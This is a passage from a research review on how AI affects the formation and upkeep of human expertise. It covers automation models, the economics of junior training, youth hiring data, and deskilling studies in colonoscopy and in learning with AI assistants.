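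Proofreaders' work became more expert as they lost simple tasks, such as placing the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, which was still one of their duties in 1977. Dispatchers' work became less expert as tasks such as rerouting telegraph circuits disappeared. As another example, Thompson told MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, that satellite navigation replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of local streets, which led to lower wages but many more drivers.

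Other forces also affected these jobs. The growth of warehousing may have created work for inventory clerks regardless of computers. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because each could do more work and businesses needed only so much of it. The model describes a tendency across hundreds of jobs and is less reliable for predicting what will happen to any one of them.

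### Which pattern AI training is likely to produce

Paying experts to demonstrate their work for AI training seems likely to push professions toward the inventory clerks' pattern. Developers mostly want problems their models can't yet solve, so experts record the harder parts of their jobs. If the recorded judgment has an effect, it should mostly be to help models take over expert tasks, which would open the work to less-trained people at lower pay.

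However, somebody may still have to check what the model produces, and checking can require the most expertise of any task. Suppose a legal job consists of four tasks. Organizing documents takes no training, interviewing clients takes one year, drafting memos takes three, and judging whether a memo is right takes five. If AI organizes the documents and drafts the memos, the firm still needs people with five years' training. Like the accounting clerks, they now spend more of their day on the hardest task.

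If the firm also stops checking the memos, interviewing becomes the hardest task left, and people with a year of training can do the whole job. The same AI model can therefore produce either pattern, depending on whether the firm keeps paying for checks. A fall in lawyers' pay would not show whether the checks had become unnecessary or the firm had dropped them to save money.

Licensing could delay the change. If the law allows only qualified lawyers to advise clients, people with a year of training can't take the job just because it has become easier. Lawyers might then stay well paid for some time while using less of their skill, so steady pay would be weak evidence that they could still catch errors.

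Automation can also create demand for new expertise. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of research by Autor and three colleagues, reports that new kinds of work pay more because they require knowledge that few people have. Public policy can help create such work. In the United States, wartime factory building in the 1940s seems to have moved local workers into better-paid and more expert jobs. A law requiring qualified people to check certain AI decisions might do the same for overseers, as long as it set a standard for the check. If the law required only a signature, employers could use the cheapest person allowed to sign.

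### What wages and schooling leave out

These historical studies measured job titles, pay, employment and schooling, which are only loosely connected to workers' ability to catch a machine's mistakes. None of the studies tested that ability.

Pay measures what employers or customers will give for a skill, not how much of it people have. When satellite navigation arrived, taxi drivers who had memorized a city's streets still knew them and could notice when the device gave a bad route. Drivers who started ten years later may never have learned the streets, which would leave them unable to check the device. Wage figures show a fall in the value of knowing the streets in both cases.

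A rising average can also hide the loss of a particular skill. Suppose a town has 90 laborers, whose jobs require six years of schooling, and ten shoemakers, whose trade requires the equivalent of ten years. The average is 6.4 years. Two generations later, all 100 workers have office jobs that require 11 years. The average has risen by more than four years, but nobody in the town can tell by feel whether a sole will come loose. Something similar happened when American factories adopted electricity. According to research that Atack and colleagues cite, schooling became more valuable while demand for manual dexterity fell sharply.

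People can check a shoe or a machined part without knowing how to make one, so they could probably still spot bad shoes about as well after hand shoemaking declined.

But knowledge of the hand methods quickly became scarce. For about three quarters of the products, the government's agents in the 1890s could not get details of these methods from rural workshops near the factories and had to search for employers or workers who had once used them. In one case the information dated from 1813. If inspecting factory goods had required the ability to make them by hand, competent inspectors would already have been hard to find.

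Inventory clerks are a more worrying precedent than shoemakers, because computers took over some of their checking too. A clerk who used to compare prices with the government's support price could have noticed that a program was using last year's figure, but one who had only counted boxes might not. Inventory clerks earned $1.87 less an hour in 2018 than in 1980, but the pay data don't show how many wrong prices went unnoticed.

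Old inspection records might come closer to an answer. If a factory kept count of the defects its inspectors caught and those that customers found later, a historian could calculate how good the inspectors were:

detection rate = defects inspectors caught ÷ (defects inspectors caught + defects customers found)

If inspectors stopped 90 bad pairs of shoes and customers returned another ten, the inspectors' catch rate would be 90%. Comparing the rates of inspectors who had once made shoes by hand with those of inspectors who never had would help show whether making things teaches people to check them. The rate would not count faults that customers overlooked, which is a small problem for shoes but a large one for legal advice. The Hand and Machine Labor study would have been a natural place to start looking for factories where this comparison was possible, but it left out factory names, and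 Congress later had the original records destroyed.

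## Entry-level jobs and the making of new experts

Shoe factories eventually had to rely on inspectors who had never made a shoe by hand. If AI takes over the routine work that trains beginners, law firms and software companies may likewise run short of reviewers who have done the work they check. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop.

### What beginners learn from routine work

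A junior lawyer who has read 200 ordinary leases is likely to notice an odd clause in the next one. The learning theorists Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger described how newcomers to a trade begin with low-stakes, peripheral tasks and take on central ones as they become competent. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) apply this idea to software engineering, where beginners used to fix minor bugs and write routine code. They also draw on research by Manu Kapur, who found that people understand a problem better if they try to solve it and fail before a teacher explains it, so smooth early success can be a sign of shallow learning.

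Juniors also learn by watching. Catalini and colleagues point out that part of an expert's skill is knowing what to ignore. A partner may skip most of a 60-page contract and go straight to four clauses, and an associate in the room learns which clauses to read. Real work also exposes people to failures that theory doesn't predict, such as a clause that seems harmless until the tenant goes bankrupt.

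Some routine work teaches very little. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) mentions interns who take coffee orders and aspiring chefs who shuck oysters all day. If AI removed only the dullest tasks, beginners might learn faster. But employers can't easily see which tasks matter for learning. As Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) points out, a memo an analyst wrote with a lot of AI help can look just like one the analyst struggled through alone.

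### Who pays for the training

The economist Gary Becker explained that firms hesitate to pay for skills workers can take elsewhere, because a rival that spends nothing on training can hire the workers once they have learned. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano writes that professional firms solved this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour and recover the cost of training before the associate left.

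Suppose a law firm spends $60,000 worth of its partners' time training an associate, whose routine work brings in $80,000 more than the associate's salary. The firm gains $20,000. If AI takes over most of that work and the associate brings in only $30,000 above salary, the firm loses $30,000. The trained lawyer might still be worth $200,000 to future clients and employers, but the firm would receive little of that, so it stops hiring beginners.

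A single law firm can safely cut junior hiring because it can recruit experienced lawyers from its rivals. If every firm does the same, there will eventually be no experienced lawyers available to recruit. Brookings calls this a coordination failure, and adds that outside hires lack the knowledge of a firm's clients and history that its own juniors build up over the years.

### The missing junior loop as an equation

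Catalini and colleagues describe the loop with an equation for S, the stock of human experience that people use to direct and check AI:

change in S per year = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σT_sim)^(1−γ) − d × S

- T_e is time spent on education.
- T_m is time spent on measurable work, which serves as practice.
- T_sim is time spent on simulated practice.
- σ, between 0 and 1, is how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work.
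- γ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight of education. Practice has the remaining weight, 1 − γ.
- δ is the rate at which study and practice produce experience.
- d is the share of experience that fades each year.

The equation multiplies education by practice, so people who study but never practice gain no experience. The economists argue that γ is well below 1 for many high-stakes tasks, but they don't measure it.

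Suppose practice has a weight of 0.7 and there is no simulation. A trainee lawyer drafts documents for 20 hours a week until AI takes over half of the drafting. If the trainee studies as much as before, new experience forms at this fraction of the old rate:

(10 ÷ 20)^0.7 ≈ 0.62

Halving practice therefore cuts the formation of new skill by about 38%.

Restoring it would take ten hours a week of simulation if an hour of simulation taught as much as an hour of real drafting, or 20 hours if it taught half as much. Five hours a week of the less effective kind would reduce the cut from 38% to about 28%. Extra study is a poor substitute, because the trainee would have to study five times as much to make up for the lost practice:

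2^(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 5

Clients pay for real drafting but not for simulated contracts, so someone else has to cover the cost of those 10 or 20 hours. Catalini and colleagues expect trainees to go from earning while they learn to paying to practice.

The 38% depends on the assumed weight and on every hour of practice being equally useful. The loss would be smaller if AI took over the formatting and left the trainee the difficult clauses, and larger if it did the reverse.

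The total stock of experience would also fall much more slowly than the rate at which new experience forms. If the stock had previously been steady and 5% of it faded each year, it would be only about 8% lower after five years.

### When automation harms training and when it helps

In the equation, any loss of practice is harmful unless people study or simulate more. Other economists have modeled why employers offer training and what beginners gain from it, and in some of their models automation can improve training.

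Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, assume that juniors can't afford to buy their training and can't credibly promise to pay for it later, so they pay with menial work. AI raises the floor, since a junior is useful only after learning enough to outperform it. It can also raise the ceiling by making fully trained people more productive. What matters is the ratio between the two:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

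If this ratio is above e, about 2.718, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose a novice who barely outperforms AI produces $100,000 of work a year and a fully trained lawyer produces $300,000. The ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If better AI raises the novice's figure to $150,000 and the trained lawyer's to $360,000, the ratio falls to 2.4, and training is no longer certain to be as profitable as before, even though trained lawyers produce more. Below the threshold, according to *Training in the Age of AI*, seniors have less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter, so further advances in AI could end whole careers.

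Universities could help by teaching people enough to start work with more than the minimum skill a job requires, an approach Rayo favors. Otherwise, a rise in that minimum shuts beginners out, as in Autor and Thompson's model of jobs that lose their easy tasks.

Training can also get worse while the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) assumes that novices learn the tacit knowledge of the expert they work beside. The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices would pay for a place, but they have no savings, their wages can't go below zero, and they can't borrow against what they will learn because a lender can't repossess it. They can offer only their labor, which AI makes less valuable.

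Suppose an outstanding litigator handles one large case at a time and needs four juniors. AI takes over half of the juniors' work, so the litigator keeps two, and the other two find jobs with a mediocre lawyer. Those two learn less and will have less to teach their own juniors later. In Ide's model, this slows economic growth even though output rises at first.

In the model, automation improves training if it lets the best experts take on enough extra work. If the litigator can now run three cases at once, with two juniors on each, she trains six juniors instead of four. New tasks that need a lot of junior labor also improve training. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI looks more like displacement than this expansion, but notes that nobody has yet tracked which mentors the displaced juniors end up with.

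*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the knowledge that a community shares. In the model, people who work out an answer to their own problem also learn something general that helps others. For example, a doctor who investigates one patient's strange reaction to a drug might discover something worth telling other doctors. If AI supplies good advice about that patient, the doctor may reasonably skip the investigation, and then other doctors learn nothing from the case.

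In the economists' model, general knowledge eventually disappears if AI's advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort in response. Better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn always help. In an extension of the model, knowledge doesn't disappear completely if AI can generate some of it without people. The MIT Stone Center summarizes the economists' proposed remedy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on how accurate their advice may be.

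*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut back their effort, though the prediction of collapse depends on it. It also criticizes the main model's assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Robbins adds in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no older generation to teach the young. The model therefore explains why working professionals might stop adding to their field's knowledge, but explains little about apprenticeship.

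Nobody has measured the expertise leverage ratio across a profession either. The models show ways training could fail, but not how likely each one is. Most research so far has counted jobs. Those counts can show that firms are hiring fewer beginners, but not whether juniors have worse mentors or make less effort to learn.

### Evidence on junior hiring

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records through June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that were in the data throughout. The economists divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, then compared employment at each age since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

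Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses in the economy as a whole. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. (The 13% and 16% that earlier versions of the study reported came from a different method, so they don't show how fast the gap has grown.)

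The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Those already employed haven't been leaving their jobs at unusually high rates, and base pay has barely changed. The employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

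Other sources also show employers favoring experience. Brookings describes a study by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger covering 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Firms that adopted generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment barely changed. But early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. Catrinescu cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that entry-level postings fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose 14.7%. About 30% of applications for entry-level jobs came from people with more than ten years' experience, so beginners also faced more competition.

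#### Interest rates, overhiring and education

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made expansion more expensive. Technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, were also starting to cut back. Yu and Moon note that entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. The table compares employment growth since November 2022 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

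| What the estimate accounts for | Growth in the most exposed fifth compared with the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Remote work | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept growing long after rates peaked. Overhiring may explain some of the gap but not all of it, because the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. The exposed occupations had also already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, and then fell below it.

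Education is a more serious problem for the claim that AI is responsible. Accounting for education halves the gap, and the last two figures in the table are uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a slump in graduate hiring for any reason would look like an effect of AI. But AI may itself be the reason for the slump, if it is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. The economists also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

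The firms in the ADP data may also be unusual, since the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' own summary, warns that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how researchers set them up. The economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

#### Studies that find little change

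In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to study unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They chose June to August because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. The graduates' unemployment rate that summer was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and it hadn't risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one didn't change the result.

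Both studies could be right. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline, so total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. But a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and instead manages a shop has a job but won't learn to check code. Future oversight therefore depends more on which occupations beginners enter than on their unemployment rate.

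Research on other data is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that several researchers have found less hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a study by Johnston and Makridis that linked exposure to AI with higher employment across whole sectors in data through 2024. Another, by Tucker, found less hiring of young workers right after ChatGPT appeared, but some of the trend may have started earlier. In contrast to the trend in Indeed's postings, employers in a survey that Catrinescu cites planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026.

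Firms are probably hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI plausibly explains part of the decline, but how much is still uncertain.

None of these studies separates the effect of paying experts to train AI from the effect of AI in general. The timing suggests that the payments contributed little to the early decline. The gap had reached 15% by July 2025, when Mercor was about two years old and Handshake was only starting its AI training program. Other suppliers were selling expert work before then, so the payments may still have had some effect. The codifier's curse could matter more in the next few years, if experts' records help AI take on beginners' tasks that it still does badly.

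### Who does the beginners' work now

Payroll records can't show what happened to the tasks workers did. In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea and eight juniors who were about to enter the profession or had recently graduated. South Korean workers use AI on the job at almost twice the American rate, and the country's leading technology companies have largely stopped recruiting beginners in groups. Only 4.4% of IT job postings there were for entry-level positions.

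The researchers found that senior workers now use AI to do much of the entry-level work themselves. A company that once gave a small bug to a new engineer can have a senior engineer describe it to an AI model and check the fix, so no junior engineer learns from fixing it.

They also found that juniors were getting less practice before entering the job market. AI use had become so normal in university classes that individual students could hardly choose to work without it. A student who spends a weekend struggling with an assignment may learn more than classmates who finish it in an hour with AI, but risks a lower grade.

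Seniors and juniors also saw the situation differently, and the researchers think this keeps either group from correcting it. Seniors had learned to program before these tools existed, so they had skills that juniors had never had to develop.

The study included only 14 people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common these changes are. It didn't test anyone's skill, and the juniors could describe their education but not years of training at work. It does suggest that hiring more juniors wouldn't be enough if seniors kept giving AI the tasks juniors learn from.

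### How long before experts run short

A fall in hiring takes years to reduce the number of experienced people. Suppose a profession has always taken in the same number of beginners each year, and everyone works for 40 years. In 2026 the number of beginners falls by 20% and stays there. The people with at least 10 but less than 15 years' experience come from five years of hiring, so that group first shrinks in 2036:

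shortfall = 20% × years of reduced hiring in the group ÷ total years of hiring in the group

| Year | People with 10 to 15 years' experience | Everyone with at least 10 years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | No change | No change |
| 2036 | 4% fewer | 0.7% fewer |
| 2038 | 12% fewer | 2% fewer |
| 2040 | 20% fewer | 3% fewer |
| 2050 | 20% fewer | 10% fewer |
| 2065 | 20% fewer | 20% fewer |

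The supply of people with 10 to 15 years' experience would therefore start to fall after a decade and take four more years to fall by the full 20%. The total number of experts would fall much more slowly because most of them started before 2026. If everyone retired two years later, that would make up the whole shortfall in the total until about 2045. Later retirement would not help fill jobs that need people in mid-career, such as running a hospital's night shift.

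In software, hiring of beginners had begun to fall behind by 2023, which would bring the first effects forward to about 2033. The payroll figures are a poor guide to medicine, where the number of new doctors depends more on regulation and funded training places than on how much routine work hospitals have. Some of the beginners who aren't hired may also enter a profession later, at 28 instead of 23, for example.

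Headcounts could understate the loss of skill. If 20% fewer people entered and each formed skill 38% more slowly, as in the trainee lawyer's case, the profession would gain new skill at only half the old rate:

0.8 × 0.62 ≈ 0.5

The shortage arrives sooner in Catrinescu's simulation. In its main scenario, firms begin to have fewer senior staff than they need in 2032. The resulting loss affects 1.5% of work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Junior hiring is lowest in 2027 and then recovers, because juniors with AI can do work that used to require seniors. But people become seniors only by practicing on tasks that AI can't yet do, and there are fewer of those each year. If that is right, a recovery in entry-level hiring would not show that firms were training enough experts again. All the simulation's dates depend on an assumed speed of automation.

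Employers who start hiring only after a shortage appears will need many years to fix it. If hiring in the invented profession returned to normal in 2030, after only four years of weak hiring, the group with 10 to 15 years' experience would still be 16% too small in 2040 and would not fully recover until 2044.

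## Whether practicing professionals lose skill when they use AI

A shortage of experts caused by weak junior hiring would take about a decade to appear. Oversight could weaken much sooner if using AI erodes the skill of current experts, even if they all keep their jobs.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise automated industrial plants might lose skill. These operators watch for faults and take over when the automatic controls fail. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Controls tend to fail when something unusual is happening, so operators who have had little practice need more skill than usual to take over.

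Bainbridge added that people can't watch closely for rare faults for more than about half an hour. She also warned that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators would never do this. The most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practice.

If this argument applies to AI, professionals who have used it for a while should do worse when it is switched off. Colonoscopy is a good test because clinics routinely record how much doctors find with and without AI.

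### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 examinations after its arrival. The 19 doctors had an average of almost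 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At those rates, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000. Omer Ahmad of University College London called the finding the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

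But the patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If the people who had been waiting were less ill, the doctors had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but the records lacked a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. The Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) also points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, and doctors who hurry tend to find less.

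In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below their earlier unaided rate of 28.4%. In the randomized trials that Zhou cites, software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34%. The results don't show whether the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for or whether the later patients had fewer adenomas.

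The fall also varied between centers:

| Center | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Centers 1 and 3 account for about four fifths of the missing detections. They started with the highest detection rates, so their doctors may have had more skill to lose. But Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the high rates may have been partly luck, in which case they would probably have fallen anyway.

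The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after the software arrived as they did before. Advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a change, but the figures suggest that any skill the doctors lost was mostly in finding less dangerous growths.

### Norway, Japan and the trainees

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. (Yuichi Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study, so the two results don't come from rival camps.)

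The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterward. The corresponding rates for the seven less experienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate afterward differed significantly from its rate before using the software.

The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. The smallest fall that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

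detectable fall = 2.8 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂))

Here p is the starting rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examinations before and after. The 2.8 is the sum of the usual 1.96 and 0.84.

| Doctors | Examinations before and after | Change in unaided rate | Detectable fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 795 and 648 | −6.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Norway, experienced | 1,075 and 1,045 | −1.1 points | 5.5 points |
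| Norway, less experienced | 678 and 476 | +4.4 points | 7.8 points |

The true thresholds are probably higher, because the formula does not account for only a few doctors having performed all the examinations. Three of the less experienced Norwegians did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. The Polish study was also small. Chance often exaggerates the significant effects found in studies of that size, so the real fall may have been less than six points.

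The two results are therefore closer than they look, since a true loss of three percentage points would be consistent with both. Allowing for chance, the Polish fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the experienced Norwegians' final rate could be anywhere from 23%, a fall, to 31%, a rise.

The Polish and Norwegian studies also measured different things. The Polish study counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size. In the Norwegian study, doctors judged by eye whether a polyp was at least 5 mm across. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which detection software mainly helped doctors find small adenomas. If doctors come to rely on the software to find the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would miss much of the loss of skill.

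Timing may matter even more, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off once doctors stop using the software. That would be reassuring about the doctors' underlying skill, but less so for a hospital that uses the software every day and needs its doctors to work without it when it fails. The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on the software very little, since they found no more with it than without it.

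Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese center for three years. Half of the examination rooms had detection software, so the doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers used a running tally across 4,712 patients to track whether detection was rising or falling. When working without the software, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But every doctor also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. A comparison with doctors who had never used the software would have shown how much they would have improved anyway.

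AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with detection software with three who had not. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, though the timing records were incomplete. The researchers think checking the software's many false alarms taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully.

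The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and trainees' detection rates vary a lot. They ranged from 14% to 36% in earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite. If doctors' true rates typically differ from the average by five points, the averages of two random groups of three will typically differ by about four points (5 × √(2 ÷ 3) ≈ 4.1). The five-point gap could easily come from which doctors happened to be in each group.

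The colonoscopy studies make a small loss of unaided skill plausible, at least while doctors regularly use AI, but they don't establish one. Detecting a three-percentage-point fall from 28% would take about 3,500 unaided examinations before and 3,500 after, more than the Norwegian trial had in total. A better study would randomly choose which doctors get the software, so that changes in patients or experience affect both groups. It would test both groups without AI while the software was in use, and again a few months after it was removed.

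### Learning something new with AI

Professionals also have to keep learning, because laws, drugs and software tools change. Several trials have tested what people can do on their own after using AI to learn or practice something. These trials measure whether people acquire a skill, so a poor result is closer to failing to learn a skill than to losing one they already had.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to complete a task with a programming library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the AI group then averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the other group. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), a skill people need to oversee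 AI-written code. But the sample was small, and the quiz covered only one library.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger trials with 1,222 participants recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave them three more problems. The other participants worked without AI throughout.

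| Task | People analyzed | Correct on final problems, after using AI | Correct on final problems, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusion rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. The second trial excluded people based on a test they took before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six.

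A quarter of an hour is too short for adults to forget how to add fractions. The group without AI had practiced more, and the AI users may have been less willing to try. In the first and third trials, the AI users skipped significantly more of the final problems. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by giving up, whereas a doctor or lawyer usually would. The researchers tested people immediately, so the effect may have disappeared by the next day.

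*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students learned more when they could use AI. The study gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in randomly chosen computer labs could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. On a test without AI immediately afterward, these students scored about 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the rest. A week later they still led by 3.9 points, and they also wrote better essays than the other students when working without AI.

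The conditions were more favorable to learning than in the trials by Liu and colleagues. The students knew they would be tested and that their pay depended on how well they did. They were also learning facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain, whereas people get better at fractions mostly by doing them. Many people use AI at work to finish early, but here both groups spent about the same time learning, so AI couldn't reduce the students' effort that way.

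### Asking for explanations and asking for solutions

In all three papers, people who had AI do the work learned less than people who used it to understand the work. Developers who asked AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who delegated the coding or debugging scored far lower. The undergraduates who used AI as a tutor kept their gains, unlike those who had it write for them.

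In the second fractions trial, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They got 65% of the final problems right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the AI, and their choices may have reflected existing differences between them. The 12% who said they hadn't used the AI at all got 89% right, while the group that never had access got 77%. Both groups worked without help, so the gap probably reflects differences between the people in them. Such differences could also explain much of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers, even though the groups had scored about the same on three easy problems at the start.

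A trial in which researchers choose the kind of help avoids this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one that Bastani and colleagues ran with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower. The hints therefore seem to have prevented most of the harm, but they didn't raise exam scores.

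Hints don't always work. Fan also describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those given only reflection questions often failed to improve their work. Students who were also given direct advice were more likely to revise it. Beginners may need to see a solution before they can understand a hint.

How much thinking people do before they ask for help may matter more than how often they ask. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. During the middle part of the experiment, some could accept a small penalty to have AI reveal one object's position. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more. Once the researchers accounted for that, the number of requests made no clear difference. The evidence is weak, because several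 comparisons met only a lenient standard of significance and participants chose how long to think. But the findings are consistent with those of the fractions and mathematics trials.

#### Professionals at work

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes two studies of people in real jobs. In one, a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, AI improved patent lawyers' drafting. When the lawyers later worked without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or poorly. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A senior lawyer who reads an AI draft can probably see why a clause is better than the usual one, while a junior may just accept it.

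The other study covered a call center where an AI assistant suggested replies for workers to send to customers. When the assistant was down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Speed is an incomplete measure of skill, however, because a fast answer can be wrong.

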